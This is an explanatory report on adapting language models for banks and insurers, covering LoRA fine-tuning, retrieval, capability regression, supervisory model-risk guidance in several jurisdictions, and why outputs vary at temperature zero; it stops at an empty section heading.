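# Predictable behaviour and controllable trade-offs in language models for regulated financial services

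## What does it mean to adapt a language model for financial work?

A language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Banks, insurers and investment firms use these models to answer customers, read loan files, draft reports and look for signs of financial crime. Building a model from scratch is very expensive, so a firm normally takes a general one from a developer such as Meta, Alibaba or Mistral and adapts it to its own work.

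That general model, before any financial training, is called the base model. Researchers sometimes use the term only for a model that has had just its initial training on raw text. For a firm, the base model is the one it starts from, which the developer has often already trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

The firm starts with a model that is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. An "8B" model has about eight billion of them. They fill the matrices that the model applies to each input, layer by layer, to compute probabilities for the next token. No separate set of weights handles finance. The model uses many of the same weights to add up a column, keep an answer to the requested length or explain an overdraft, so a change that helps with one of these tasks can disrupt another.

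### How training changes the weights

A training program runs through text and checks, at each position, what probability the model gave to the token that really came next. It then shifts the weights by small amounts to raise that probability. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal of ordinary fine-tuning as maximising, over all the training examples, the sum

Σₜ log P_Φ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

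where x is the request, yₜ is the t-th token of the wanted text and Φ stands for the weights. These begin at the base model's values, Φ₀, and end at Φ₀ + ΔΦ. Domain adaptation, meaning further training that makes a general model better at one field's texts and tasks, comes down to choosing a ΔΦ. The methods differ in the text they use and in how much freedom they give the change.

Continual pretraining trains a model to predict every token in a large amount of raw text, with no request to answer. Ponnock (2025), in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, trained two Llama models, of one and three billion weights, on 400 million tokens of US company filings, and found that most of the improvement in predicting such filings came within the first 200 million. *SPEAR-MM* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), from the American bank Capital One, reports continual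 pretraining of a Llama model with eight billion weights on 500 billion tokens of internal business documents. A model can learn a firm's vocabulary and products this way, but raw documents contain few examples of how to answer a customer.

Supervised fine-tuning supplies those examples. Each one pairs a request with the wanted answer, and the sum above usually runs over the answer's tokens only. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025), a report from the territory's banking supervisor on trials at ten banks, describes one bank that wanted Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to draft the reports that banks file when a customer's payments look like money laundering. With better instructions and a few worked examples in the prompt, the drafts still scored below 0.02 on BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of word overlap with a reference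 text that run from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning on 1,000 annotated narratives, both scores passed 0.86. High overlap doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a draft can match the experts' phrasing closely and still name the wrong account.

### LoRA

Either kind of training can alter every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way of altering far fewer. Hu and colleagues leave each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and add a small trained update to it:

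W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer sets the rank r far below d and k, and the constant α scales the update. B starts at zero, so the adapted model (the base model plus its further training) is identical to the base model at the first step. The product BA is the same size as W₀, but it can shift the layer's output in at most r independent directions.

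*Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita, 2026) uses rank 32 throughout its experiments on financial headlines. At that rank, the two thin matrices for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix hold 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144 trainable numbers. The full matrix holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216, or 64 times as many.

An adapter for financial work can be small. In *FinVector-Market-4B*, Khaybullina (2026) adapted a four-billion-weight Qwen model to tasks such as classifying the tone of central-bank statements and setting up financial calculations. The adapter has 21.2 million trainable weights, about half a percent of the model, and training took about 32 minutes on a single graphics chip. Training was fast mostly because the corpus was small, at under seven million tokens. LoRA mainly saves memory. When Hu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, the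 memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, while training ran only about 25% faster.

How much financial skill a firm loses by training so few weights seems to depend on the task. One bank in the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's trials lost less than 3% in accuracy compared with full fine-tuning. Another, which trained a 7B model to find investment opportunities in the news, got its best results from full fine-tuning. A larger language model judged those results on 500 test articles.

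The LoRA update can be stored separately from the base model and removed later, or added into W₀ so that the adapted model runs no slower. While the update is in use, the model can lose abilities it had before, even though training leaves W₀ unchanged, because every input passes through W₀ and the update together, and their sum can behave quite differently from W₀ alone. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that training only a small number of weights guarantees that general abilities survive.

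### Supplying documents instead

A firm can also leave the model's weights unchanged and supply relevant information with each question. In retrieval-augmented generation, usually called "retrieval", the firm splits its documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and adds them to the prompt with the question. If a fee changes, the firm can replace the document the same day without retraining the model.

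The banks in the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's trials used retrieval to reduce invented answers, though this slowed responses. They found that careful prompts alone did not give consistently good output, so they combined them with retrieval and fine-tuning. Roughly, retrieval supplies facts that change, while training teaches the model consistent behaviour, such as using a house format, a way of classifying or the tone of a report. Khaybullina's design follows this split, taking current market facts from outside data services and using a calculator for exact arithmetic.

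Some firms do much of the adaptation without changing the model's weights. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five customer-support agents at Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, covering card delivery, debt management, credit limits, card management and product explanations. Much of the work went into instructions, step-by-step procedures and tool descriptions, each of which the bank versions separately and can change without retraining the model. Retrieval and prompting still depend on the base model's general abilities, however, so a model that has become worse at following instructions will also make worse use of well-chosen retrieved passages.

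### Why firms train small models when they could rent strong ones

The strongest models are available only as a service, where the customer sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. In September 2026 OpenAI began selling a version for investment bankers. Lucy (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers* that this version connects OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model to data from firms such as PitchBook. A bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines and train it further, because the developer publishes the weights. Such models are generally weaker, especially those small enough to run cheaply.

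Financial institutions usually accept the weaker model because of restrictions on customer data. Yu and Gorlla (2026), in *How Much Does the Hint Matter?*, note that customer records and trading positions are often not allowed to leave the institution's own systems, so the institution cannot send them to a developer's service. Brorsson (2026), in *Rethinking Scale*, cites European data-protection law and the card industry's security standard, and writes that in practice financial firms can use only models with fewer than ten billion weights.

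That is too strong as a general claim. The Hong Kong bank above trained a model with 32 billion parameters. HSBC has an agreement to run the French developer Mistral's commercial models on its own systems, so self-hosted models are not always freely published ones either. And the Brazilian bank Itaú serves customers through a rented model. OpenAI's *How Itaú is building generative AI for its entire customer base* (2026), a supplier's account of its own client, puts the first phase at about 300,000 customers. Data rules push firms towards models they can host, but how strongly depends on the country, the type of data and the contract a firm can get.

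Cost can also favour running a model on one's own server. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) gives the example of a mid-sized hospital with 648,000 requests a day. At the prices of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the hospital would pay $900,000 a year, while a server that could handle the load would be a one-time cost of $150,000. The server figure excludes staff and electricity, and the calculation assumes the machine is busy for twelve hours a day. A bank with lighter traffic, or with access to cheaper rented models, might find that renting costs less. Running costs also depend on the model's size. In one of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's trials, a 14B model took about half as long as a 32B model from the same family and reached about 80% of its performance.

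A firm that holds the weights also controls versions, so it can keep the model it tested for as long as it likes. With a rented model, the developer decides what changes and when. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority lists limited insight into such updates and limited room for customisation among the drawbacks of closed models. Control over versions may matter more than price to a firm that must show a supervisor what its system does.

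It is still unclear whether training is worth the effort. The law firm Charltons, in *HKMA and Cyberport Launch Second Cohort of GenAI Sandbox*, reports that the Hong Kong supervisor has asked banks to reconsider whether to train models, since newer ones may do as well with very little customisation. Small models are also improving. In late November 2026, PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* described new ones from three developers that run on a laptop or a single chip. Better small models make self-hosting more attractive but weaken the case for changing their weights.

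Firms that adapt or self-host language models mostly use them for routine work. One bank in the Hong Kong trials fine-tuned a chatbot to answer product questions in English and in both Traditional and Simplified Chinese. Another used a model to decide whether information found during customer checks referred to the customer, and sent unclear cases to compliance staff. HSBC names translating and analysing long lending files as uses, with onboarding and money-laundering checks to follow. Ashkboos and colleagues train their model to sort headlines into 35 kinds of event, and give monitoring risk and compliance language as a related use.

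### Regression, forgetting and retention

All these projects have a target score, such as overlap with expert reports or the share of headlines classified correctly. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) explains that this score is not enough because the adapted model inherits many abilities that the target test does not measure. A financial assistant needs those abilities when a customer phrases a request in an unfamiliar way.

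A capability regression is a measurable loss of an ability that a model had before it was changed. One cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier. The distinction matters because a score can change a lot even when the weights do not. Khaybullina's base model produced valid structured output in 0% of cases when the prompt did not specify the format, and in 91% when it did. A lower score after adaptation may likewise reflect a change in how the model formats its answers rather than a loss of the underlying ability.

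Adaptation can make a model forget some of what it learned earlier, but does not always do so. *IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) treats it as known that continual pretraining on raw text can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, whereas Ponnock found prediction of general text almost unchanged.

Retention is the adapted model's score on a general test as a percentage of the base model's score. If the base model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the adapted model answers 60, retention is 60/80, or 75%, and the loss is 20 percentage points. Retention can overstate how much ability remains, because some correct answers come from guessing. On a test with four options per question, blind guessing scores about 25%, so a model that scored 50% before adaptation and then lost the ability completely would still have a retention of about 50%.

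Four public tests recur in this research. GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning across many academic subjects. IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. None was designed for banking, and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority cautions that the relevance of any public benchmark depends on the use case.

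Benchmarks also differ in how much their scores vary between runs. The version of GPQA that Ashkboos and colleagues used has only 198 questions, and their base model scored 48.0%, 56.6% and 53.5% in three runs. Dividing the lowest score by the highest would give a "retention" of 85%, even though the model had no training between runs.

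## Why do supervisors want predictable behaviour, and what do their rules say?

A bank has to decide before launch whether to rely on a model and then live with that decision for months or years, whereas a researcher whose test scores vary between runs can repeat the test and report the spread. Long before language models existed, banks made such decisions through model risk management, which is a firm's rules for building, checking, approving and monitoring the models it relies on. Most of those models were formulas that estimated, for example, how likely a borrower was to default.

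### What an approval rests on

A bank might want an assistant to answer customers' mortgage questions. The developers would write down what the assistant is for, and colleagues who did not build it would then check whether it is fit for that use, a step called validation. If they found it reliable on fees and payment dates but often wrong about the charge for repaying early, the bank could approve it for fees and dates and send questions about early repayment to staff.

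Six months later the developers train the assistant further, on documents about new products. The test record now describes a version nobody uses. The new version may handle early repayment well but get payment dates wrong, while staff keep watching the early-repayment questions. The bank still has an approval on file, but staff can no longer use it to predict where the errors will be.

Supervisors want predictable behaviour because it lets banks work around a model's errors. Behaviour is predictable when tests done before a model is put into use correctly describe, within stated limits, how it then behaves. A bank can work with a model that fails on one known kind of question out of twenty, because it can keep those questions away from the model. A model that makes fewer errors overall may be harder to use safely if the kinds of question it gets wrong change with every update.

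Testing can also miss rare failures. If a validator tries 1,000 typical questions and finds no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would pass such a test roughly one time in twenty (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 100,000 questions a month, that rate would produce about 300 serious errors. So a bank has to keep monitoring a model after approving it, and needs to know that the model hasn't changed since it was tested.

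### The 2011 guidance

The best-known statement of this reasoning is *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter usually called SR 11-7. The US Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The letter is no longer in force, but much of the vocabulary that banks use for models comes from it.

The two agencies named two main sources of model risk. A model may contain errors and produce inaccurate results, or people may use a sound model for the wrong purpose or misunderstand its limits. The second source matters more for a language model than for a formula that estimates default risk. The formula accepts a fixed set of inputs, but a customer can take a chatbot outside its approved purpose by asking about something else.

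To control both, the agencies asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them dealt with. They wrote that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the launch, and lacks influence if management ignores them.

Under the 2011 letter, validation had three parts. Validators judged whether the model's design made sense and whether evidence supported it. They monitored the model in use and checked whether new products, clients or market conditions called for changes. They also compared its outputs with what later happened, such as predicted defaults with actual ones. If results consistently fell outside limits the bank had set beforehand, the bank was to adjust or rebuild the model. Banks were to review every model at least once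 a year, and to validate models they bought as well as those they built.

Two accounts differ on what prompted the letter, though both may be right. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces it to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks trusted models that underestimated how much losses would move together. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) puts more weight on new capital rules, which had led banks to use more models.

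The full 2011 text was detailed enough to suggest linking validators' pay to the quality of their work, and it said boards or their delegates should review model policies every year. It was formally non-binding, but as Sullivan & Cromwell point out, the agencies tied parts of it to "supervisory expectations", which left banks unsure what would happen if they departed from it.

The letter defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which never fitted language models well. A program that scores the risk of a payment clearly met that definition, but one that drafts a paragraph about the payment arguably did not. Still, the agencies added in a footnote that banks should also keep rigorous control over approaches outside the definition.

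### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises banks, replaced the 2011 text with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Federal Reserve numbers it SR 26-2 and the OCC numbers it Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's covering bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the OCC examiners' handbook on the subject, along with a 1997 text on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering.

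The basic reasoning remains. Validation still "evaluates whether models perform as expected", and it generally comes before a model's first use. A bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validation if it tells users about the limitations and adds controls, such as restricting what the model is used for. People who challenge a model still need expertise, independence and enough standing to get changes made.

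The guidance is much less detailed than the 2011 letter. Sullivan & Cromwell note that the agencies no longer set an interval for validation, write much less about independence and do not explicitly call for contingency plans in case a supplier's model becomes unavailable. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also narrowed the definition of model risk to "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 letter also included damage to a bank's reputation. On a strict reading, an assistant that misinforms many customers at no cost to the bank now carries little model risk, though the bank's legal duties to those customers are unchanged.

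How much work a bank should do on a model now depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can sometimes measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the model is for, and the agencies generally treat models that help meet regulatory requirements as riskier. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

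Several passages in the guidance would suit an adapted model well. When a bank extends a model to a new use, sound practice includes analysing that use further and reviewing the existing controls. When performance departs meaningfully from expectations, the bank considers adjusting or redeveloping the model. When a bank customises a supplier's model, it should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments as part of validation. Training Qwen or Llama on the bank's own documents closely resembles this kind of customisation.

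But a footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending a payment, from the guidance. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to use their general risk management practices to decide on suitable controls. Sullivan & Cromwell read this to mean that the general expectations for a bank's risk management still apply to generative models. That seems right, but a validator can learn little from those expectations about what to test.

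The scope of the exclusion is unclear because the agencies do not define "generative". The financial headline classifier in the experiments by Ashkboos and colleagues is a language model, so it is technically generative. But it chooses one of 35 labels, which an older kind of classifier could also do, and the guidance would cover the older kind. The same task could therefore fall inside or outside the guidance depending on which technology a bank picks.

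The guidance has little direct force even where it applies. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank would therefore not face criticism just for skipping validation, but it could face action if the omission led to unlawful lending decisions or if the practice itself endangered the bank.

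The agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They do not appear to have published it as of early December 2026.

### "Super Intelligence" in the examiners' framework

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a supervisory framework for its examiners. An executive order that took effect in the autumn of 2026 made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the federal government's name for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The term therefore covers a simple chatbot that explains overdraft fees, not just machines that surpass humans. The OCC explains in a footnote that the framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest.

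The OCC's supervisory framework for bank examiners places no new duties on banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners may use it to decide what to look at, but they are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. For example, if a chatbot gives a customer the wrong interest rate, that is a familiar compliance or operational problem, even though the cause is new.

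The main principle is that controls should be stricter where a failure could do more harm. The OCC says, for example, that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. In April, the agencies instead distinguished systems by type of technology. Examiners who follow the November framework would presumably judge a headline classifier by the harm a mislabelled headline could do, whatever kind of model it uses.

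The framework has sixteen components. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, covers those most relevant to adapted models. The OCC regards some established model-risk principles as instructive. It says a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its model-risk work to a system's possible consequences, its rate of change, its "non-determinism" (the tendency to give different outputs for the same input) and its reliance on third-party or continuously updated models.

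Banks may set their monitoring metrics and alarm thresholds according to how much variation they expect, and may track both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. The average alone isn't enough because a version of the mortgage assistant that answers 99% of questions correctly could do more harm than one that answers 98%, if its errors now include telling customers in arrears that they can stop paying.

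The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how much is at stake. Third-party risk is a separate component, which the OCC groups with testing, documentation and internal audit as sources of evidence that controls still work. By that logic, a bank that uses someone else's base model would need some evidence of its own about how the model behaves, beyond the developer's published scores.

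This text puts more emphasis on changes than the April one. Morrison Foerster report that a bank may document what a system is and isn't designed to do "before deployment and after a material change", and reassess its risk when material changes occur. Privacy questions may come up again whenever the model, provider, data or purpose changes. Further training on a new corpus changes at least the model and the data. The bank, and then the examiner, decides whether that change is "material". The text uses the word "may" throughout.

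### Suppliers, states and questions from examiners

A bank's responsibility for outside models also depends on general rules about suppliers, which American agencies are rewriting. In September 2026, they proposed replacing their 2023 guidance with a less prescriptive text, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. The proposal is still open for comment, and the agencies have moved the deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026).

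Supplier rules work best when a bank has a supplier it can question. A bank that rents a model can ask for notice of updates in the contract, but one that downloads free weights may have no contract with the developer beyond a licence, and no one obliged to explain how the model was trained.

Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, working alongside the federal agencies, supervise about 79% of American banks. In September, the article adds, the state agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Most American banks are far below the $30 billion mark at which the federal agencies expect their April guidance to become relevant, so the state playbook may be more practical for many of them.

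Three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have also questioned banks directly about their use of advanced AI, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The regulators asked whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems and whether they use technology developed in China, among other questions. The question about China is awkward for anyone adapting a small model, because Alibaba's Qwen models are among the usual starting points. However, the sources were mostly worried about cyberattacks and financial stability, which are different problems from a model getting worse at arithmetic without anyone noticing.

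### How other jurisdictions treat a changed model

Britain has kept a single set of principles for all kinds of model. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, put its supervisory statement SS1/23 into effect in May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative outputs, so a system that writes text can fall within it. These firms should have their models independently validated, monitor their performance and revalidate them periodically. The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how firms treat customers, has relied on its existing rules instead of writing separate ones for AI.

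The European Union has gone furthest towards binding law. Its AI Act of 2024 classes two financial uses as high-risk: assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Systems that detect financial fraud are exempt from the credit category. Most of the projects described so far, such as chatbots for product questions or drafts of suspicious-payment reports, would fall into neither category. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

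The Act also has the most explicit test for when a changed system needs a new assessment: the change must be a "substantial modification". This is a change, made after the system has gone on the market or into use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment. It must also either affect compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider set in advance and documented at the first assessment are not substantial modifications.

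A lender might adapt a language model to help score loan applicants. If its first assessment describes yearly retraining and the limits within which performance must stay, a normal round of retraining should not trigger a new assessment. If the lender then uses the same system to price life insurance, it needs a new assessment because the purpose has changed. The text is less clear about planned retraining that damages an ability nobody thought to test. A lender would be unwise to assume that planning the retraining is enough if it did not also plan for the effects.

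A bank can also become a "provider" itself, with the duties of a manufacturer, if it turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk system. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that someone who modifies such a model takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Hardly any financial adaptation comes near that. Capital One's 500 billion tokens, an unusually large amount for a bank, are about 3% of the 15 trillion that Meta reports for Llama 3. A rule based on computing power will not cover most capability regressions, because even a short training run can do a lot of damage.

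Unlike the American agencies, Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, expressly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. The definition is in Guideline E-23, which was published in September 2025, takes effect in May 2027, and covers both banks and insurers. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that cover generative AI and agents and would apply to all financial institutions. Hong Kong's supervisor warned in its 2019 high-level principles on AI for banks that a model's behaviour may change after launch.

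| Text | Who or what it covers | Force | Testing and monitoring | Change that prompts a new look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, April 2026 | Mostly banks above $30 billion; generative and agentic AI excluded | No criticism for non-compliance alone | Validation, usually before first use; monitoring in line with materiality | New use; customised supplier model; unexpected performance |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Examiners of OCC-supervised banks; mainly generative and agentic AI | No duties for banks | Scaled to consequences and expected variation | Material change |
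| UK SS1/23 | Firms with approval for internal capital models | Supervisory expectation | Independent validation, monitoring, periodic revalidation | Material model change |
| EU AI Act | Credit scoring; life and health insurance pricing | Law, with fines | Accuracy and robustness over the system's life; monitoring after launch | Substantial modification |
| Canada E-23 | Federally regulated banks and insurers | Supervisory expectation from May 2027 | Review and monitoring in line with the model's risk | Significant modification |
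| Singapore proposal | All financial institutions | Guidelines, once final | Testing before use and monitoring after it | Left largely to the firm's change controls |
| Hong Kong principles, 2019 | Banks | Supervisory guidance | Validation before launch; periodic review | Behaviour that changes after launch |

Outside the EU, the trigger in rules on model changes is nearly always a word like "material" or "significant", which the firm is first to interpret. This is often workable for a formula, because a developer who changes one coefficient in a default model can calculate which borrowers' scores will move and by how much. Nobody can yet do the same for a change to several million weights in a language model, so a firm may have to test the new version before it can know whether the change was material.

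### Do supervisors demand identical outputs?

The supervisory texts don't require an AI system to give the same answer every time, though people who build these systems for banks often assume they do. Such a requirement would make most language models unusable in their ordinary settings, because they choose each token partly at random.

The 2011 letter comes nearest to it. In that letter, the Federal Reserve wanted testing to show that a model is "accurate, robust, and stable". "Stable" could be read as giving the same output every time, but the letter also says that "all models have some degree of uncertainty and inaccuracy", and advises banks to allow for this, for instance by adjusting the output conservatively or giving it less weight. Banks were also using models with random elements at the time. A common way to value a complicated contract is to simulate thousands of possible futures,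 and two runs with different random numbers give slightly different prices. Validators accept the difference if it is small enough for the model's intended use.

In the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies refer to "acceptable performance ranges", which implies that results may vary. The OCC's framework goes further by naming non-determinism as something a bank may adapt its controls to. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their life. This requires a consistent level of performance rather than identical wording. Two differently worded explanations of a fee can both be accurate, and repeating a wrong explanation word for word does not make it accurate.

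Firms still have good reasons to want repeatability, meaning the same output when the same input is run again. It lets an investigator reproduce a bad answer and look for its cause, and it helps an auditor check that the version in use is the one the bank approved. A lender that gives two identical applicants different decisions may also have trouble justifying them, regardless of the guidance on models. These reasons apply to particular uses, such as credit decisions, and don't justify a general rule that outputs must be identical.

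### How prescriptive should the guidance be?

The American Bankers Association welcomed the April 2026 text as making room for responsible innovation, and there is a serious case for that view. The old methods fit language models badly. A bank can check a predicted default against what the borrower later did, but usually no later event shows whether a chatbot explained an overdraft well, so somebody has to read the answer and judge it. As American Banker's contributor argues, applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to such systems created uncertainty about compliance, which slowed even thoughtful projects.

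Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. A supervisor who had prescribed tests in 2023 would probably have chosen benchmarks that all current models pass. Rules that require documents also tend to produce paperwork without ensuring that the tests are useful. A long validation report can leave out the questions a confused customer would ask. The OCC and FDIC have made a similar argument about supervision as a whole. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes new standards meant to direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation.

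Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, notes that the federal guidance stopped short of rules for AI, but argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) that examiners already have tools for making sure these systems operate safely. Examiners' wide powers to act against "unsafe or unsound" practices support his argument. An examiner who found a bank retraining a lending model every week without testing it would not need a rule specific to AI to object.

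The opposing case is strongest on timing. If failing to validate brings no criticism by itself, the supervisor's clearest chance to act comes after something has gone wrong. That is a poor way to deal with capability regression, because a better score on the financial task can hide the loss of another ability until a customer needs it. Validation is meant to catch such problems early, though its value often isn't obvious until it finds one.

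The American Banker contributor accepts that the 2011 framework had to be dropped for these systems, but objects that the agencies did not replace it. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and challenges its generative models, so the bank has to guess what answer will satisfy them. The later November framework reduces this guesswork by showing what examiners may look at, but does not remove it, because it sets no expectations for banks.

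The piece's statistics are less persuasive than its argument. It cites a 978% rise in American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. Hardly anyone was using generative AI in 2021, so almost any number of lawsuits in 2025 would have produced a large percentage rise. The figure also covers all industries, not just finance. Supporters of lighter guidance also lack good evidence. A slower launch is a drawback, but nobody has published figures comparing the harm from delay with the errors that stricter validation would have caught.

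Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the agencies to drop their new limits on supervisory criticism because of the risks from AI. The concern is mainly security, but the limits would also affect an examiner who noticed that a bank had not retested an adapted model.

The two sides may disagree less about adapted models than they seem to. Prescribing particular benchmarks, thresholds or yearly deadlines would probably do little good, because a model can change five times in a year or not at all. It would be much easier to defend a short expectation that banks retest a model after changing its weights, including for abilities the training was not meant to affect. The April guidance's passage on customised supplier models already contains most of what is needed, and the agencies could extend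 it to generative AI without telling banks which tests to run.

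## Can a language model be made to give the same answer twice, and is that enough?

A bank that retests a model after changing its weights will find that some answers differ. To tell whether the change caused this, it needs to know how many answers would have differed if it had rerun the old version. That number can be large, even with settings meant to eliminate randomness. Engineers can now remove this variation on machines they control, but a model that always gives the same answer to the same input may still be unpredictable in ways that matter more to customers.

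### Four meanings of "predictable"

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant, "What will it cost me to repay my loan early?" The assistant correctly answers that the charge is one month's interest. It has repeatability, because it produces exactly the same text every time the bank reruns the question.

Another customer with the same kind of loan asks, "If I clear my loan in March, is there a penalty?" This time the assistant says no. The question means the same thing, so the assistant isn't stable under rewording. The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers measure consistency either by paraphrasing the input or by generating several outputs from the same input. The loan assistant would do well on a test with identical inputs and badly on one with paraphrases.

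The assistant might also attach a confidence score of 95% to both answers. If only 70 out of every 100 answers with that score are right, the score overstates the assistant's accuracy, and the bank can't use it to decide which answers staff should check. The bank may also have tested the assistant only on personal loans, in which case it doesn't know whether the answers about car loans are good and can't say what the assistant's limits of use are.

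Repeatability is the easiest of these to test. A program can compare two outputs without being given the right answer, but measuring accuracy or finding the limits of use takes someone who knows the bank's loan terms. This may be one reason engineers have made much more progress on repeatability.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A bank can try to remove the randomness in a model's choice of tokens by setting its temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token. Even then, the same question often produces different answers.

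The AI company Thinking Machines Lab published the best-known demonstration in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* in September 2025. Its researchers gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City".

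The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If a computer kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round to 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010. A language model computes an enormous number of such sums for every token. The differences are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. The rest of the answer then builds on different text.

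On a server, the order of addition depends on how busy the machine is. The server collects requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. Each core of the graphics chip can work out whole sums by itself when the batch is full, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a long sum between several cores and combine the parts at the end. A customer may therefore get different answers to the same question depending on how many other people are using the system.

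Thinking Machines Lab found that when a model is answering questions, the same batch always gives the same result. The variation in answers therefore does not come from the unpredictable order in which the cores finish their work, which many engineers had blamed. Numerical precision does affect the variation, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) proposes doing all the arithmetic in 32 bits to make rounding errors smaller, while storing the weights as 16-bit numbers to save memory.

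Retrieval can also make answers vary, for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. If two passages match a question about equally well, the search system may return them in a different order next time, so the model receives a different prompt even though the customer typed the same words. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, fix the order by sorting passages from company filings by relevance score and breaking ties by filing section and passage number. It's unclear how much this helped, because they report in an appendix that changing the retrieval order made no difference at temperature zero.

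### What it costs to remove the variation

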